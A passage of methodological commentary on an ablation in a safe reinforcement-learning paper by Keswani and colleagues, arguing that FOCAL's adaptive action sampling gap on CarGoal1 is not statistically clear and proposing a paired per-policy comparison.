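There is good reason to run more of these experiments, but they need honest reporting as much as rankings do. In another test, Keswani and colleagues compared FOCAL's adaptive action sampling with three fixed alternatives. On CarGoal1, the adaptive version's cost was 0.80 times the limit, while the fixed versions' costs were between 1.36 and 1.63 times the limit. The table gives no measure of spread for these figures. In the main results, the adaptive version's standard deviation on that task was 0.33 over three runs. If the fixed versions vary as much and the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the smallest gap is about 0.56 ± 0.75, which includes zero.

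But the change affects only how a trained policy picks its actions, so all four versions could have used the same three trained policies. If they did, comparing the versions policy by policy could give a much clearer answer, and would require only the 12 costs behind the four averages.
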